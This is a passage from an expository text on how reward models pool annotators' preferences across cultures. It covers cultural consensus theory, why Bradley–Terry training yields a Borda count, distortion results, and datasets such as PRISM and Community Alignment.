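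To check that informants share a single key, the researcher puts the corrected agreement between every pair of them in a square table, or matrix, and calculates its eigenvalues. Each eigenvalue measures how much of the pattern of agreement one underlying dimension accounts for. If they do share a key, the only dimension that matters is how well each person knows it, so the first eigenvalue should be several times the second. The informants' scores on that dimension, called loadings, should also all be positive. The students' first two eigenvalues were 13.95 and 2.71. Researchers now often require a ratio of at least 3 to 1, as *Food Salience and the Nutrition Transition in Kiribati* does.

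It is easy to work out how the two cultures would do on this test. Take 60 people from the first and 40 from the second, with the same 90% accuracy, and ignore chance variation:

| Share of questions on which the cultures differ | First eigenvalue to second | Loadings on the first dimension |
|---|---|---|
| All | There is no second dimension | Positive in one culture, negative in the other |
| Half | 1.5 to 1 | Positive in the larger culture, zero in the smaller |
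| A quarter | 3.2 to 1 | All positive |
| A tenth | 9.5 to 1 | All positive |

When two cultures differ on every question, only the negative loadings show that there are two, so the ratio alone would mislead a researcher. When they differ on half the questions, the ratio is far too low for a single culture. But when they differ on a quarter or fewer, the data pass the test for a single culture, and the answer key gives the larger culture's answers to the disputed questions. At a quarter, the method also rates members of the larger culture as about 0.75 competent and members of the smaller one as about 0.62, although everyone's competence in their own culture is 0.8. This seems a realistic danger, because two cultures may agree on nearly every question about manners and still differ about condolences.

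### Diseases in Guatemala

Romney and colleagues applied the test to interviews Weller had carried out in a Guatemalan town of about 21,000 people. She had asked informants to sort 27 diseases by whether they were contagious and by whether they needed hot or cold medicine, a traditional distinction in Latin America.

For contagion, the first dimension accounted for 69% of the variation among the 24 informants and the second for 8%. All the loadings were positive, and the average competence was 0.82. All the informants agreed, for example, that measles is contagious and arthritis is not. The method assigned each disease to a category with more than 99.99% confidence.

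That confidence is about what people in the town believed. Of the 24 informants, 17 classed polio as not contagious, although it spreads from person to person. A doctor could correct them about polio, but has no special authority on what people in the town think.

The hot and cold medicines gave a very different result. Among 23 informants, the first two dimensions accounted for 23% and 20% of the variation, and 11 informants had negative loadings. Romney and colleagues checked whether there might be two cultures by analysing the 12 informants with positive loadings separately, but those 12 didn't share an answer key either. They concluded that the informants shared no coherent set of beliefs on the subject. A simple vote would have hidden this, because it gave a majority answer for every disease, even though the majority was only 12 to 11 for seven of them.

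### Criticisms of the method

The anthropologist Aunger (1999), in *Against Idealism/Contra Consensus*, tested the method on interviews with 450 people from several ethnic groups in the Ituri Forest, in the Democratic Republic of the Congo, about the foods they avoided. The answer key kept changing as he reran the analysis on different parts of the data, for instance without the youngest people or some of the questions. Keys from random samples of a single ethnic group varied almost as much as keys from different ethnic groups. A person's estimated competence also depended on whom Aunger grouped them with, and the results didn't show which grouping was right. He acknowledged that some of his choices broke the method's unwritten rules, so its supporters may not accept all of this. But a developer who recruits annotators has to make similar choices, usually knowing less about the people.

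Aunger also argued that agreement is a poor sign of a shared culture. In one study he cites, Americans, apparently thinking of spiciness and serving temperature, classified foods as "hot" or "cold" about as consistently as people who had a traditional system for doing so. People who do have such a system must have learned it from one another, yet they often disagree about it. This matters a great deal to an anthropologist who wants to know how beliefs spread, but less to a developer who only wants to know what answer a group would give.

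The word "competence" can also mislead. Pothugunta and Lalor (2026), in *Carefully Considering Culture*, used the theory to compare ten language models with people in 10 countries who had answered the World Values Survey, an international poll. On some subjects the models had higher competence scores than the people. Pothugunta and Lalor warn that the higher scores mean only that the models were closer to the majority's pattern of answers, not that they knew the culture better. Their formula also discards the sign of each loading, so it would give equally high scores to members of two cultures with exactly opposite answers.

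Romney and colleagues said that the method is for shared beliefs and that personal preferences would need other models. It suits a question like "Which poster would people here find attractive?" but not "Which poster do you like?"

### One culture at a time

Condorcet's reasoning works for a culture-relative judgement if all the judges come from one culture and mostly know its standards. Romney and colleagues calculated that just nine informants with an average competence of 0.7 are enough to settle at least 95% of a set of true-or-false questions with 99% confidence. So analysing a handful of people from the second culture separately would reveal its answer about condolences, but adding thousands more people to the mixed pool would not.

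If the sample mixes cultures, the developer needs a way to tell them apart. The developer could ask people where they come from, although a country may contain several cultures. Another option is to infer the groups from people's answers. *Harnessing Collective Intelligence Under a Lack of Cultural Consensus* (2023) builds on a version of consensus theory that allows several answer keys at once.

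Working from the answers requires a record of who made each choice, and people who have judged many of the same questions. Preference datasets may have neither. In InstructGPT's data, most comparisons were each judged by a single contractor, so there are few matching answers to count, and pooling ignores who made each choice. *A statistical model for aggregating judgments by incorporating peer predictions* (2017) notes that consensus models can't be applied to a single question.

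## What does one reward model learn from people whose standards differ?

A pooled reward model has to give each response a single score, even when the people whose choices it learned from applied different standards. Training settles their disagreements by a rule, even if the developer didn't choose one. Under idealised conditions, that rule is the Borda count. It can favour a response that most people would reject in a direct comparison, and the winner can depend on which other responses the language model wrote.

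### Hidden context

In the usual theory of preference learning, each response a has a utility u(a), a number for how good it is. Siththaranjan and colleagues replace this with u(a, z), where z is hidden context that the reward model doesn't receive. For the condolence message, z might be the annotator's religion. A person with context z chooses a over b if u(a, z) is greater than u(b, z), and picks either with equal probability if the two are equal. The pooled data contain only p(a, b), the share of all choices between a and b that went to a.

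Siththaranjan and colleagues use the variable z for facts about the annotator, the criterion the annotator had in mind, and random errors of judgement. This is mathematically convenient, but it means a devout annotator's considered preference and a tired annotator's mistake enter the data in the same way.

The prompt sometimes shows which standard applies. Anthropic had asked annotators to judge some responses for helpfulness and others for harmlessness. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained models on the combined data without specifying the criterion, but the models could infer it from the prompt because most prompts in the harmlessness part were attempts to provoke harmful answers. Similarly, a pooled model might learn to prefer the religious message when the request mentions a funeral mass. The difficulties below arise when the request doesn't show whose standard applies.

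### Why training gives a Borda count

Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that a reward model trained with the Bradley–Terry method ranks responses by Borda count, the average probability that a person prefers a response to the other candidates. They assumed unlimited data, pairs drawn uniformly at random, and scores that can take any value independently of one another.

To see why this holds, imagine raising the score of response a slightly. The penalty falls on the comparisons that a won and rises on the ones it lost. Training has reached the minimum when these effects cancel for every response, which happens when

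Σ σ(r(a) − r(c)) = Σ p(a, c), summing over every other response c.

The left side sums the model's predicted chances that a will beat each rival, and the right side sums the actual proportions. So training gets each response's total right, even if it gets individual pairs wrong. Of any two responses, the one with the higher score also has the higher predicted total, because it has a better than even chance against the other and a better chance than the other against each remaining response. Since the predicted and actual totals are equal, ranking by score gives the same order as ranking by Borda count.

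*AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) traces this equation to a 1929 paper on tournament results by the mathematician Ernst Zermelo. The survey belongs to a fast-growing literature that applies social choice theory, the mathematical study of collective decisions, to AI training. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (An and Du, 2026) notes that developers can end up with the Borda count even when they intend to take no position on how to combine people's preferences.

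### Three condolence messages

Suppose that the language model writes three condolence messages: a secular one, a religious one, and a bland one that says little more than "Sorry for your loss". Of the annotators, 60% rank them secular, religious, bland, and the other 40% rank them religious, bland, secular. With unlimited data, training would give the following scores, if we set the bland message's score to zero:

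| Message | Preferred to secular | Preferred to religious | Preferred to bland | Average | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secular | – | 60% | 60% | 60% | 1.24 |
| Religious | 40% | – | 100% | 70% | 1.55 |
| Bland | 40% | 0% | – | 20% | 0 |

The religious message gets the highest score, although 60% of people rank the secular one first. From these scores, the Bradley–Terry formula predicts that 42% would choose the secular message over the religious one, but 60% would. More data wouldn't correct this error, because no set of three scores can reproduce all three percentages.

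If the developer removes the bland message, the secular one wins by 60% to 40%, although nobody has changed their mind. The bland message changes the result because comparisons with it show that 40% of people rank the secular message last and nobody ranks the religious one last.

Halpern and colleagues give a version of the theorem for cases where some responses appear in comparisons more often than others. In this example, it implies that the religious message wins if bland drafts make up more than a fifth of the candidate responses, and the secular message wins if they make up less. So with four almost identical secular drafts, one religious draft and one bland one, the secular message would win. Language models often produce many paraphrases of the same answer, and the number of paraphrases is a poor guide to what people want.

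The survey describes a remedy that gives less weight to responses with many near neighbours. The developer must then decide when two responses count as near. Adding "She is with God now" to a secular condolence message adds only five words, but a measure that treated the two versions as duplicates would not capture the difference that matters most to the family.

Under the Borda count, people can also gain by misreporting their preferences. If the secular 60% falsely claimed to prefer the bland message to the religious one, the religious message's average would fall from 70% to 40% and the secular message would win. To plan this, an annotator would need to know a lot about everyone else's preferences, so the risk seems greater when an organised group supplies the feedback than when a company hires contractors.

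When several people have judged the same pair, many developers keep only the majority's choice in the training data, which can also change the result. According to Halpern and colleagues, training on such data follows the Copeland rule, which ranks responses by how many majority contests they win. The secular message wins both of its contests, so it would now come first.

### How far the theorem applies to real reward models

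In a small simulation by Siththaranjan and colleagues, the learned scores closely followed the Borda count and differed from average utility wherever the hidden variable mattered. But a real reward model is a neural network that scores responses to many prompts, so it can't adjust each score independently.

This limitation can break even the simplest guarantee, that if every annotator prefers one response to another, the preferred response will rank higher. An unrestricted Borda ranking always meets this guarantee. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (2024) studied reward models that score a response by a weighted sum of its fixed features. Halpern and colleagues, four of whom worked on that paper, explain that such a model can break the guarantee because training chooses the weights that best fit all the comparisons overall, which may get a unanimous one wrong. Hollender and Kraiczy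 (2026) extended this result to richer kinds of reward model. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) reports that they also showed that suitably reweighting the training loss can restore the guarantee.

Pooling preferences differs from an election in other ways too, and *Mapping Social Choice Theory to RLHF* (2024) cautions that these differences may affect how far familiar voting theorems apply. For example, an election has a fixed list of candidates, whereas a reward model must score responses that nobody has compared, for users who were never annotators. So the theorem is best treated as a description of what pooling does when nothing else goes wrong.

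### How strongly people care

Many people would say that the best message is the one with the highest average utility, which takes into account how much each person gains or loses. Rankings don't contain that information. Imagine two towns, Easton and Weston, where people rank the three messages exactly as before but differ in how much they care:

| | Secular | Religious | Bland |
|---|---|---|---|
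| Easton: utility for the 60% | 10 | 8 | 0 |
| Easton: utility for the 40% | 0 | 10 | 5 |
| **Easton: average** | **6.0** | **8.8** | **2.0** |
| Weston: utility for the 60% | 10 | 1 | 0 |
| Weston: utility for the 40% | 8 | 10 | 9 |
| **Weston: average** | **9.2** | **4.6** | **3.6** |

In Easton, most people would be nearly as happy with the religious message, but the devout minority would get nothing from the secular one. In Weston, the devout would be content with any of the three, but the majority would get almost nothing from the religious message. People in both towns make the same choices, so a reward model trained in either town would put the religious message first. That ranking maximises average utility in Easton but does badly in Weston. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that no method that learns only from such choices can always rank responses by average utility, even with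 unlimited data.

A Borda count scores a response by how high it stands in each person's own ranking, so it tends to give extreme likes and dislikes less weight than average utility would. Siththaranjan and colleagues illustrate the danger with an imaginary chatbot that advises American students on college admissions. Most of its users come from well-off families and would rather not read about Pell Grants, which help students from poor families pay for college. The chatbot learns to leave the grants out, which makes the answers slightly better for most users and much worse for the few who need the money. But Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that it could also be dangerous to cater to whoever has the most extreme preferences.

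Real people are less consistent than the residents of Easton. Someone who slightly prefers the religious message might choose it 60% of the time, and someone who strongly prefers it 95% of the time, so the proportions contain some information about the strength of a preference. However, a person who cares twice as much as that can't choose it much more often. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) used this kind of model in *Distortion of AI Alignment* to ask whether standard methods satisfy users even on average. They measured distortion, which is the best achievable average utility divided by the average utility a method delivers, in the worst case consistent with the data.

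Halpern and colleagues summarise the results in terms of a number η, which increases with how reliably people choose the response they like better. If utilities run from 0 to 1 and η is large, choosing the response with the highest Borda count has a worst-case distortion of at least about η. No method that uses one anonymous comparison per person can guarantee a distortion below about η/2. Reliable choices make distortion worse because people who always choose their favourite never show how much they prefer it.

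### Finding the groups behind anonymous choices

Comparing several responses doesn't necessarily show whether an even split comes from opposed groups or from one undecided population. Suppose half the people in Norton rank the messages secular, bland, religious, and the other half rank them in reverse. In Sutton, half rank them bland, secular, religious, and the other half do the reverse. Every pair splits 50–50 in both towns, as it would if everybody tossed a coin. Yet the bland message is everyone's second choice in Norton and half the population's favourite in Sutton.

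A developer therefore couldn't use pooled comparisons to find the message that the most people ranked first. Siththaranjan and colleagues used a similar pair of populations to prove that, among voting rules that award points by rank, only the Borda count and its equivalents can be calculated from such data.

We can learn more if we assume that each group follows its own Bradley–Terry model. *On the identifiability of mixtures of ranking models* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) proves that with two such groups and at least five responses, the exact proportions for every pair almost always determine both groups' scores and their relative sizes. Five is a natural threshold because five responses make ten pairs, giving ten known proportions for nine unknowns (four score differences in each group and the relative size of one group). Four responses give only six proportions for seven unknowns.

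"Almost always" allows for exceptions. For example, if two equally large groups have exactly opposite scores, every pair will split 50–50 no matter how strongly the groups disagree. *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry Model* (2026) distinguishes generic identifiability, which permits rare exceptions like this, from strict identifiability, which permits none. A theorem in *Learning Mixtures of Plackett-Luce Models from Structured Partial Orders* (2019) implies that pairwise choices never strictly identify two or more groups. Exactly opposite groups are presumably rare, but nearly opposite groups would be very hard to separate with a realistic amount of data.

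Zhang and colleagues set aside the problems of limited data and computation. Those problems are severe for a chatbot, because people write a wide variety of prompts and annotators may compare each pair of responses only once. A developer would have to combine evidence from many prompts, assuming that the same groups reappear across them.

Linking two choices to the same person makes the task much easier. Suppose each resident compares the secular message with the bland one, and then the bland message with the religious one. Everyone who chooses secular over bland will then choose bland over religious in Norton, but religious over bland in Sutton. Coin-tossers will give all four combinations equally often. Halpern and colleagues report that, under fairly mild assumptions, two comparisons per person are enough to recover the whole distribution of preferences, whereas a single comparison per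 person isn't enough to tell an indifferent population from an evenly divided one. They also report that asking people to pick the best of three responses, or recording how long they take to decide, can help.

Some datasets already link choices made by the same person. The InstructGPT contractors' rankings are an example, but the standard training loss treats each ranking as separate pairs, so it doesn't use the fact that one person made all the choices.

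Even a perfect analysis would not label the groups it found. It might find that 40% of annotators share a set of scores, but someone would have to examine the responses they favoured to work out that these annotators were devout. It also would not show which group a new user belonged to.

### Predicting a spread of scores

Siththaranjan and colleagues proposed a way to detect disagreement without linked choices. Their method, distributional preference learning, predicts a range of scores for each response instead of a single number. In one version, the model gives each response a mean μ and a standard deviation σₐ, which measures the spread, and predicts that a will beat b with probability

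Φ((μₐ − μ_b) / √(σₐ² + σ_b²)),

where Φ converts its input into a probability using the normal distribution, much as the logistic function does in the Bradley–Terry model. If the means differ by 1 and both standard deviations are 0.5, the prediction is 92%. If one of them is 3, it falls to 63%.

This extra freedom would help with the three condolence messages. One good fit gives the bland message a mean of 0 and the religious message a mean of 1, both with a standard deviation of 0.3. It gives the secular message a mean of 5.6 and a standard deviation of 20. The model would predict that 59% prefer secular to religious, 61% prefer secular to bland and 99% prefer religious to bland, very close to the true figures of 60%, 60% and 100%. The secular message gets a wide spread because it loses 40% of the time even to the bland message, which always loses to the religious one.

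A developer who saw that spread would learn that the secular message divides people, but not that the devout are the ones who dislike it. The formula also treats the scores of the two responses as independent, so it can't represent that the people who most like one message are the ones who least like another. The developer still has to choose, because the secular message has the highest mean, while the religious one does best on a cautious rule that judges each response by the low end of its range.

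For their main test, Siththaranjan and colleagues returned to Anthropic's data on helpfulness and harmlessness. The prompts had revealed which criterion applied, so they had GPT-3.5 relabel a random half of the comparisons by the opposite criterion. They estimated how much of the variation in utility came from the responses and how much from hidden context. The responses accounted for 89% of the variation in a model trained on helpfulness alone, 77% in one trained on harmlessness alone and 53% in one trained on the mixture. A second version of the method gave lower figures but the same pattern.

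On jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer, an ordinary reward model trained on the mixture scored the harmful response higher 25% of the time. The second version of the method, combined with the cautious rule, cut this to 13%, while accuracy in predicting which responses people found helpful fell only from 68% to 66%.

These results show that the method can detect a conflict between two criteria that the researchers had mixed in equal parts. A cultural disagreement that affects a few prompts and involves a small minority of annotators would be much harder to detect. Caution also has a drawback when people disagree about taste, since it penalises any poster that some people love and others hate.

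### The case for pooling, and some alternatives

Siththaranjan and colleagues show that the Borda count ranks responses by average utility if, roughly, hidden context affects every response in the same random way. This condition may fairly describe annotators who share a standard and occasionally make mistakes. The condition fails for condolences, because people's religion affects how they judge the religious and secular messages far more than how they judge the bland one.

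The Borda count can also be defended as a way of finding a compromise. Halpern and colleagues explain that it favours responses with broad acceptance over those with narrower, more intense support. Critics reply that this rewards blandness, but in the example the bland message came last and everyone ranked the winner first or second. The Borda count seems a sensible way to choose a notice that an employer sends to all its staff.

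The theoretical case against pooling has also become less clear. Gölz and colleagues found that the distortion of RLHF can grow exponentially as people's choices become more reliable. In *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited*, Oko, Ulichney and colleagues re-examine that result for a version of RLHF that clips the scores to limit how extreme they can be. They focus on the mismatch between the responses in the training data and those the language model wrote before RLHF, and their subtitle calls RLHF "a Decent Utilitarian Aligner". Nika Haghtalab is an author of both papers, so the second is more a refinement of the first than a rebuttal. Even if RLHF does well on average, it could still serve a small culture badly.

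Some researchers would replace the single score. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) draws on a voting rule that may choose a random mixture of responses. No other mixture would beat the chosen one, on average, in a vote. This avoids an arbitrary choice when majorities prefer a to b, b to c and c to a. Halpern and colleagues report that the rule achieves the best possible worst-case distortion, about η/2. But if one response wins a majority against every other, the rule always selects it. It would send the secular message every time, and the devout 40% would never receive the one they wanted.

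*Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (2025) proposes making a model's behaviour reflect each group's share of the population. Suppose 60% of families prefer the secular message and 40% prefer the religious one. A language model that sent the messages in those proportions, without any information about the family, would give 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 52% of families their favourite on average. Sending the secular message every time would satisfy 60%. Matching the proportions makes more sense for concert posters, where a designer may want to see several styles before choosing one.

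## Do preference datasets record cultural differences at all?

A preference dataset can record a cultural difference only if it includes choices that people from different cultures would make differently. No analysis can recover a disagreement that those choices don't contain. Suppose a developer shows annotators from a devout town and a secular one two condolence messages, both secular, one warm and the other stiff. Nearly everybody in both towns will choose the warm one. The towns will then appear to agree in the data, although most people in the devout town would have chosen a religious message if they had seen one.

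### Early evidence from many countries

The largest early collection of such choices was about self-driving cars. *The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad et al., 2018) describes a website that asked visitors whom a car should spare when it couldn't save everyone. In one example from Quartz's *The East and West have very different ideas on who to save*, the choice is between three elderly people crossing a street and two adults and a child in the car. The website collected 40 million decisions in ten languages from 233 countries and territories. According to Quartz, about 2.3 million people took part, and the published analysis covered the 130 countries with at least 100 responses.

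In *The Moral Machine experiment*, countries fell into three clusters. According to *Self-driving cars learn from us about who to sacrifice in a crash* (2018), a news article from the security company Sophos, the Western cluster contained North America and much of Europe. The Eastern one included Japan, Taiwan, Indonesia, Pakistan and Saudi Arabia, and the Southern one included Latin America and some countries with French influence. The experiment also found that the differences between countries correlated with their institutions and deep cultural traits.

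This is good evidence that national averages differ on at least one kind of moral question. However, the participants were whoever visited the website, not representative samples of their countries. With millions of decisions, even a small difference between averages is easy to detect, and the clusters don't show how much people from the same country disagree. The researchers also designed both outcomes of every dilemma so that people always had to choose between the considerations being studied. In a preference dataset, a language model writes the options, which may not offer such a choice.

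For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) collected ratings of chatbot answers in late 2023 from 1,500 English speakers born in 75 countries, recruited through the company Prolific. Each participant completed a survey about their background and values, and was then asked to hold six conversations: two about anything, two about something important to them, and two about something controversial in their community. Up to four of 21 language models answered the opening prompt, and the participant rated each answer on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The researchers gave no guidelines on what makes a good answer. They linked every rating to the participant's profile, including religion and country, so anyone who uses the data can see much of the context that is usually hidden.

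The ranking of the models depended on where participants came from. PaLM 2 ranked four places lower among participants in the US than it did overall. A Llama model ranked seven places lower in Asia, and a Mistral model seven places higher in Africa. But Kirk and colleagues found that rankings based on 100 randomly chosen participants were very noisy, so some of these shifts may be chance. Some may also reflect one country rather than a continent, because most regions in the study included only a few countries.

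The evidence of disagreement between individuals is stronger. Seven religious and seven non-religious participants asked whether God exists, and Kirk and colleagues report that differences between people persisted even when their prompts meant the same thing. In the US sample, no model was the favourite more than 45% of the time when it appeared with other models. When the model was chosen by 100 white Americans instead of a representative sample of 100, the population as a whole did slightly better on average, but non-white Americans did worse.

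### What people asked for in their own words

PRISM's survey also asked participants to write a few sentences telling an AI system how to behave. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale (2026), in *What Do People Actually Want From AI?*, sorted all 1,500 answers by the values they mentioned. Almost half (49%) asked for truthfulness, and no other value reached 25%.

People who asked for truth meant different things by it. Some wanted expert consensus, some wanted every side of an argument, and others wanted facts that are unpopular or politically incorrect. People also disagreed openly on other subjects, for example whether an AI system should seem human. About 15% mentioned this, and of those, 57% wanted it to seem human and 33% did not.

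Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale found some differences between regions. Latin American participants were 13 percentage points less likely to ask for truthfulness. Participants from Germanic Europe were 21 points more likely to ask for prudence, which included admitting uncertainty, and those from Nordic countries were 19 points more likely to ask for customisation. The researchers had no hypotheses in advance and tested many combinations, so they offer these results only as ideas for later research. The two human coders agreed only moderately when they sorted the same answers (a kappa of 0.49, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). The answers averaged 40 words, and someone who didn't mention truthfulness may have taken it for granted.

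The more useful finding for reward modelling is that people attached conditions to their requests. They wrote that an AI system should never sound human "unless otherwise asked", or should avoid aggressive language unless the user wanted it. Someone might want condolence messages to leave out God unless the user has mentioned a faith. That rule would suit both the devout town and the secular one, but people can't express it by choosing between two messages. A reward model would have to infer it from many choices, on some prompts that mention religion and some that don't.

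### Meta's survey of five countries

PRISM's participants rated whatever the models happened to write. Researchers at Meta designed a survey in which the options differed in the values they expressed. Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, based most of it on two dimensions that the political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel had found in the World Values Survey:

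- **Traditional versus secular-rational values.** Traditional values emphasise religion, family ties, authority and national pride. Secular-rational values give more weight to reason and individual choice, and are more open to social change.
- **Survival versus self-expression values.** Survival values emphasise economic and physical security, and go with lower trust in outsiders. Self-expression values emphasise individual autonomy, tolerance, the environment and a say in public decisions.

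Inglehart and Welzel derived the dimensions from answers to questions such as how important God is in a person's life and whether abortion can be justified. Meta's 60 prompts were much more ordinary, and included "Who were the Normans?", a request for productivity tips, and a request for a funny toast at the wedding of a groom the user once dated. About 70% of the prompts had responses that differed on one of the two dimensions, and the rest tested attitudes to gender roles or individualism.

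The polling company YouGov recruited a nationally representative sample of 3,000 adults in each of the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each person saw 20 of the prompts, with four responses to each. One was the default response of Meta's model Llama 3.3 70B. The researchers had picked the other three from responses that Llama wrote when asked to express different values. For a prompt on the first dimension, these three were traditional, secular-rational and balanced. Professional translators put the prompts and responses into French, Italian, Portuguese and Hindi.

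Zhang and colleagues scored each participant on the first dimension by averaging their choices, counting each traditional choice as 0, each balanced choice as 0.5 and each secular-rational choice as 1. They scored the second dimension the same way, with survival at 0 and self-expression at 1. In every country, most people were near the middle, but a substantial share fell clearly into each of the four combinations of values.

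The five countries' distributions looked similar. Zhang and colleagues report that the dimensions did not explain variation between countries on these prompts, although they do on the World Values Survey. They suspect this is because the prompts were ordinary and non-political, which seems plausible. A Brazilian and a French person may disagree about God but still want the same productivity tips. A country's position on a values survey therefore may not predict which chatbot answers its people will like.

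However, some of the spread within countries is probably due to chance. The scores exclude choices of the default response, which people chose 61% of the time in the US, 53% in Italy, 51% in France, 45% in Brazil and 35% in India. An American saw about 14 prompts on the two dimensions, so only five or six choices counted, or about three per dimension if the prompts were evenly divided. If people made three choices at random among the other three responses, about 30% of them would score at most one-sixth or at least five-sixths. Random choices would also produce similar distributions in every country, centred on the midpoint.

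Luck probably isn't the whole explanation. Before the main survey, the researchers asked about 200 people in each country to write the responses they would have liked to receive. Those answers, along with people's choices among prepared responses, showed that the two dimensions were especially good at distinguishing one person's preferences from another's. But the distributions alone can't show how much of the spread comes from stable differences in values.

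### What language models offer

Zhang and colleagues then gave the same prompts to 21 language models, including versions of GPT, Claude, Gemini and Llama, and collected 20 responses to each prompt from each model. A judge built on GPT-4o compared every response with the balanced one that people had seen and classified which way it leaned. For responses that the researchers had labelled by hand, the judge's classification matched their label 80–91% of the time, depending on the language and the dimension.

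In English, nearly every model leaned towards secular-rational and self-expression values. The researchers say the models' responses aligned with only 41% of human preference scores. This is the share of people who, on each dimension, scored at least as high as the lowest-scoring model. The other 59% were more traditional or more survival-oriented than every model, or both.

The 41% describes the range of values the models expressed, not the share of people they please, and it is subject to the uncertainty in people's scores. Americans chose Llama's default response over three others 61% of the time, whereas random choice would have given 25%. Perhaps the default was often the best answer, or perhaps many people don't mind what values are implicit in an answer about public speaking.

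The models' French, Italian and Portuguese responses leaned the same way, though less consistently. In Hindi, some models gave more traditional and survival-oriented responses. A developer who collects choices in several languages may therefore get a wider range of candidate responses, but would need to translate those responses to find out whether speakers of different languages disagree about the same options.

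For a preference dataset, what matters most is whether the candidates shown together differ. Developers usually generate them by asking a model the same question several times, with some randomness in its choice of words. Across the 21 models, a set of four such responses contained at least one traditional response only 15% of the time on average, and at least one survival-oriented response 30% of the time. (Zhang and colleagues also say that models failed to produce even one traditional or survival-oriented response in 60–80% of cases. The averages imply 85% for traditional responses and 70% for survival-oriented ones.)

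More randomness didn't reliably help, because it changes the wording more than the values. When GPT-4o was asked four times to chat with someone who was procrastinating, all four responses began "Of course!" and most of them asked what was on the user's mind. Someone who wanted to be told to get back to work would have had to choose the least bad of the four.

### Asking for responses that differ

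Suppose a model has a 4% chance of writing a religious message each time a developer asks for a condolence message. Four separate requests will produce at least one religious message with probability 1 − 0.96⁴, or about 15%. To raise that probability to 60%, the developer would need about 22 responses, which is far too many for an annotator to read and compare. The developer needs so many because the requests are independent, so after writing three secular messages, the model is no more likely to make the fourth one religious.

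Under negatively correlated sampling, including one kind of response in a set makes similar responses less likely to appear in it. Zhang and colleagues did this by asking a model to write all four responses at once and to make them "represent diverse values". Their prompt did not mention religion, security or either of the two dimensions. The share of sets with at least one traditional response rose from 15% to 60%, and the share with at least one survival-oriented response rose from 30% to 53%. GPT-4o's responses to the procrastinating user now included an offer to talk through the unfinished task, a suggestion to start with five minutes of work, and a reminder that life isn't all about productivity.

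One model sampled in this way was more useful than 21 different models sampled in the usual way. The researchers also tried to train language models towards each of the four values, using GPT-4o as the judge in place of annotators. This generally worked much better with the new candidates than with PRISM's original ones.

This is an easy remedy for a serious problem, but it has limits. Even with the new method, 40% of the sets contained no traditional response and 47% no survival-oriented one. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that they measured the improvement only on the two Inglehart–Welzel dimensions, and that it might be smaller for other kinds of difference. The method also depends on how well the model predicts what a devout person would like. If the model's religious message is clumsy, devout annotators may choose the secular one because it is better written, and the data will understate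 how much they wanted prayers.

Changing the mix of candidates can also change which one a pooled reward model ranks first, as it did with the three condolence messages. This matters less if the developer records who made each choice and analyses the groups separately.

### The Community Alignment dataset

Meta used the method to build Community Alignment, a public dataset of 233,319 comparisons that Zhang and colleagues collected during 2025 from 3,603 annotators in the same five countries. They told annotators to go by their own opinions rather than what they thought the company wanted, whereas InstructGPT's contractors had tried to infer what the user wanted. For the opening prompt of each conversation, three of the four candidate responses came from negatively correlated sampling and the fourth was Llama's default response. Annotators explained 44% of their choices in writing.

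The table compares the dataset with PRISM and with Anthropic's data on helpfulness and harmlessness, using figures that Zhang and colleagues compiled.

| | Anthropic's data | PRISM | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparisons | 169,352 | 27,172 | 233,319 |
| Annotators | 115 | 1,500 | 3,603 |
| Links each choice to a person | No | Yes | Yes |
| Comparisons not in English | 0% | 1% | 66% |
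| Median comparisons per annotator | Unknown | 19 | 67 |
| Annotators per prompt | 1 | 1 | At least 10 for 2,582 prompts |

The last two rows matter most for finding groups with different standards. Cultural consensus theory can only be applied to people who have answered many of the same questions, and neither of the older datasets includes such people. In Community Alignment, a researcher can look for annotators who repeatedly agree with one another, without assuming that the groups follow national borders. The written explanations could then help show what the members of a group have in common.

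The annotators are still not typical of their countries. All of them had to know some English, because the instructions were in English and the researchers needed to check the written explanations. About half of the French annotators had done at least some graduate study. In India, 69% were men and 74% were under 35. People over 55 often needed help with the software by video call. Zhang and colleagues selected a subset of 2,215 people that roughly matches each country's age, gender and ethnic mix, but they could not balance it by education and warn against treating it as fully representative.

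The researchers also told the model that generated the shared prompts to avoid politics, physical and mental health, and human rights, among other subjects. These are among the subjects on which we would most expect cultures to differ. Annotators could raise religion, family or politics in their own prompts, but usually only one person judged the responses to each of these. The dataset covers only a few months, and finding out whether people's judgements change would require surveying the same people repeatedly.

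### How much does a person's country explain?

A much larger comparison of chatbots seems to suggest that nationality hardly matters. Prolific's *The State of HUMAINE* covers 23,707 people in the UK and the US and 51 language models, with data up to June 2026. Each participant talked to two unnamed models about a subject of their choice and said which was better overall and on four aspects, such as communication style and trust. Prolific says age, country, education and ethnicity together explain only about 1% of how people judge.

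That sentence combines a measurement of judgement style with one of comment length, and neither measures which response people chose. Prolific sorted votes into styles by whether a person's ratings on the four aspects agreed with their overall choice. In about 42% of votes, nearly all the ratings agreed with the choice. In 41%, the choice depended on some aspects while the others were tied, and in 17% at least one aspect favoured the losing model. These styles had almost no association with demographic group (a Cramér's V of about 0.05, where 0 means no association and 1 a perfect one). The 1% figure is how much of the variation in the length of people's optional comments demographic group predicted. Prolific later uses the same figure to argue that age and country can't predict an individual's vote, which is a separate claim.

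Prolific, which makes its money by recruiting research participants, published this report but does not release the conversations, so outsiders can't fully check it. The finding isn't obviously self-serving, because Prolific supplies demographically balanced samples. But the report recommends measuring participants' psychology instead, which would also require recruiting people.

Even if demographics did explain only 1% of people's choices, the differences between countries could still matter. Imagine two countries of equal size. In one, 55% of people prefer the sparse concert poster, and in the other 45% do. Each country's share is five percentage points from the overall average of 50%, so nationality explains

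0.05² / (0.5 × 0.5) = 0.01,

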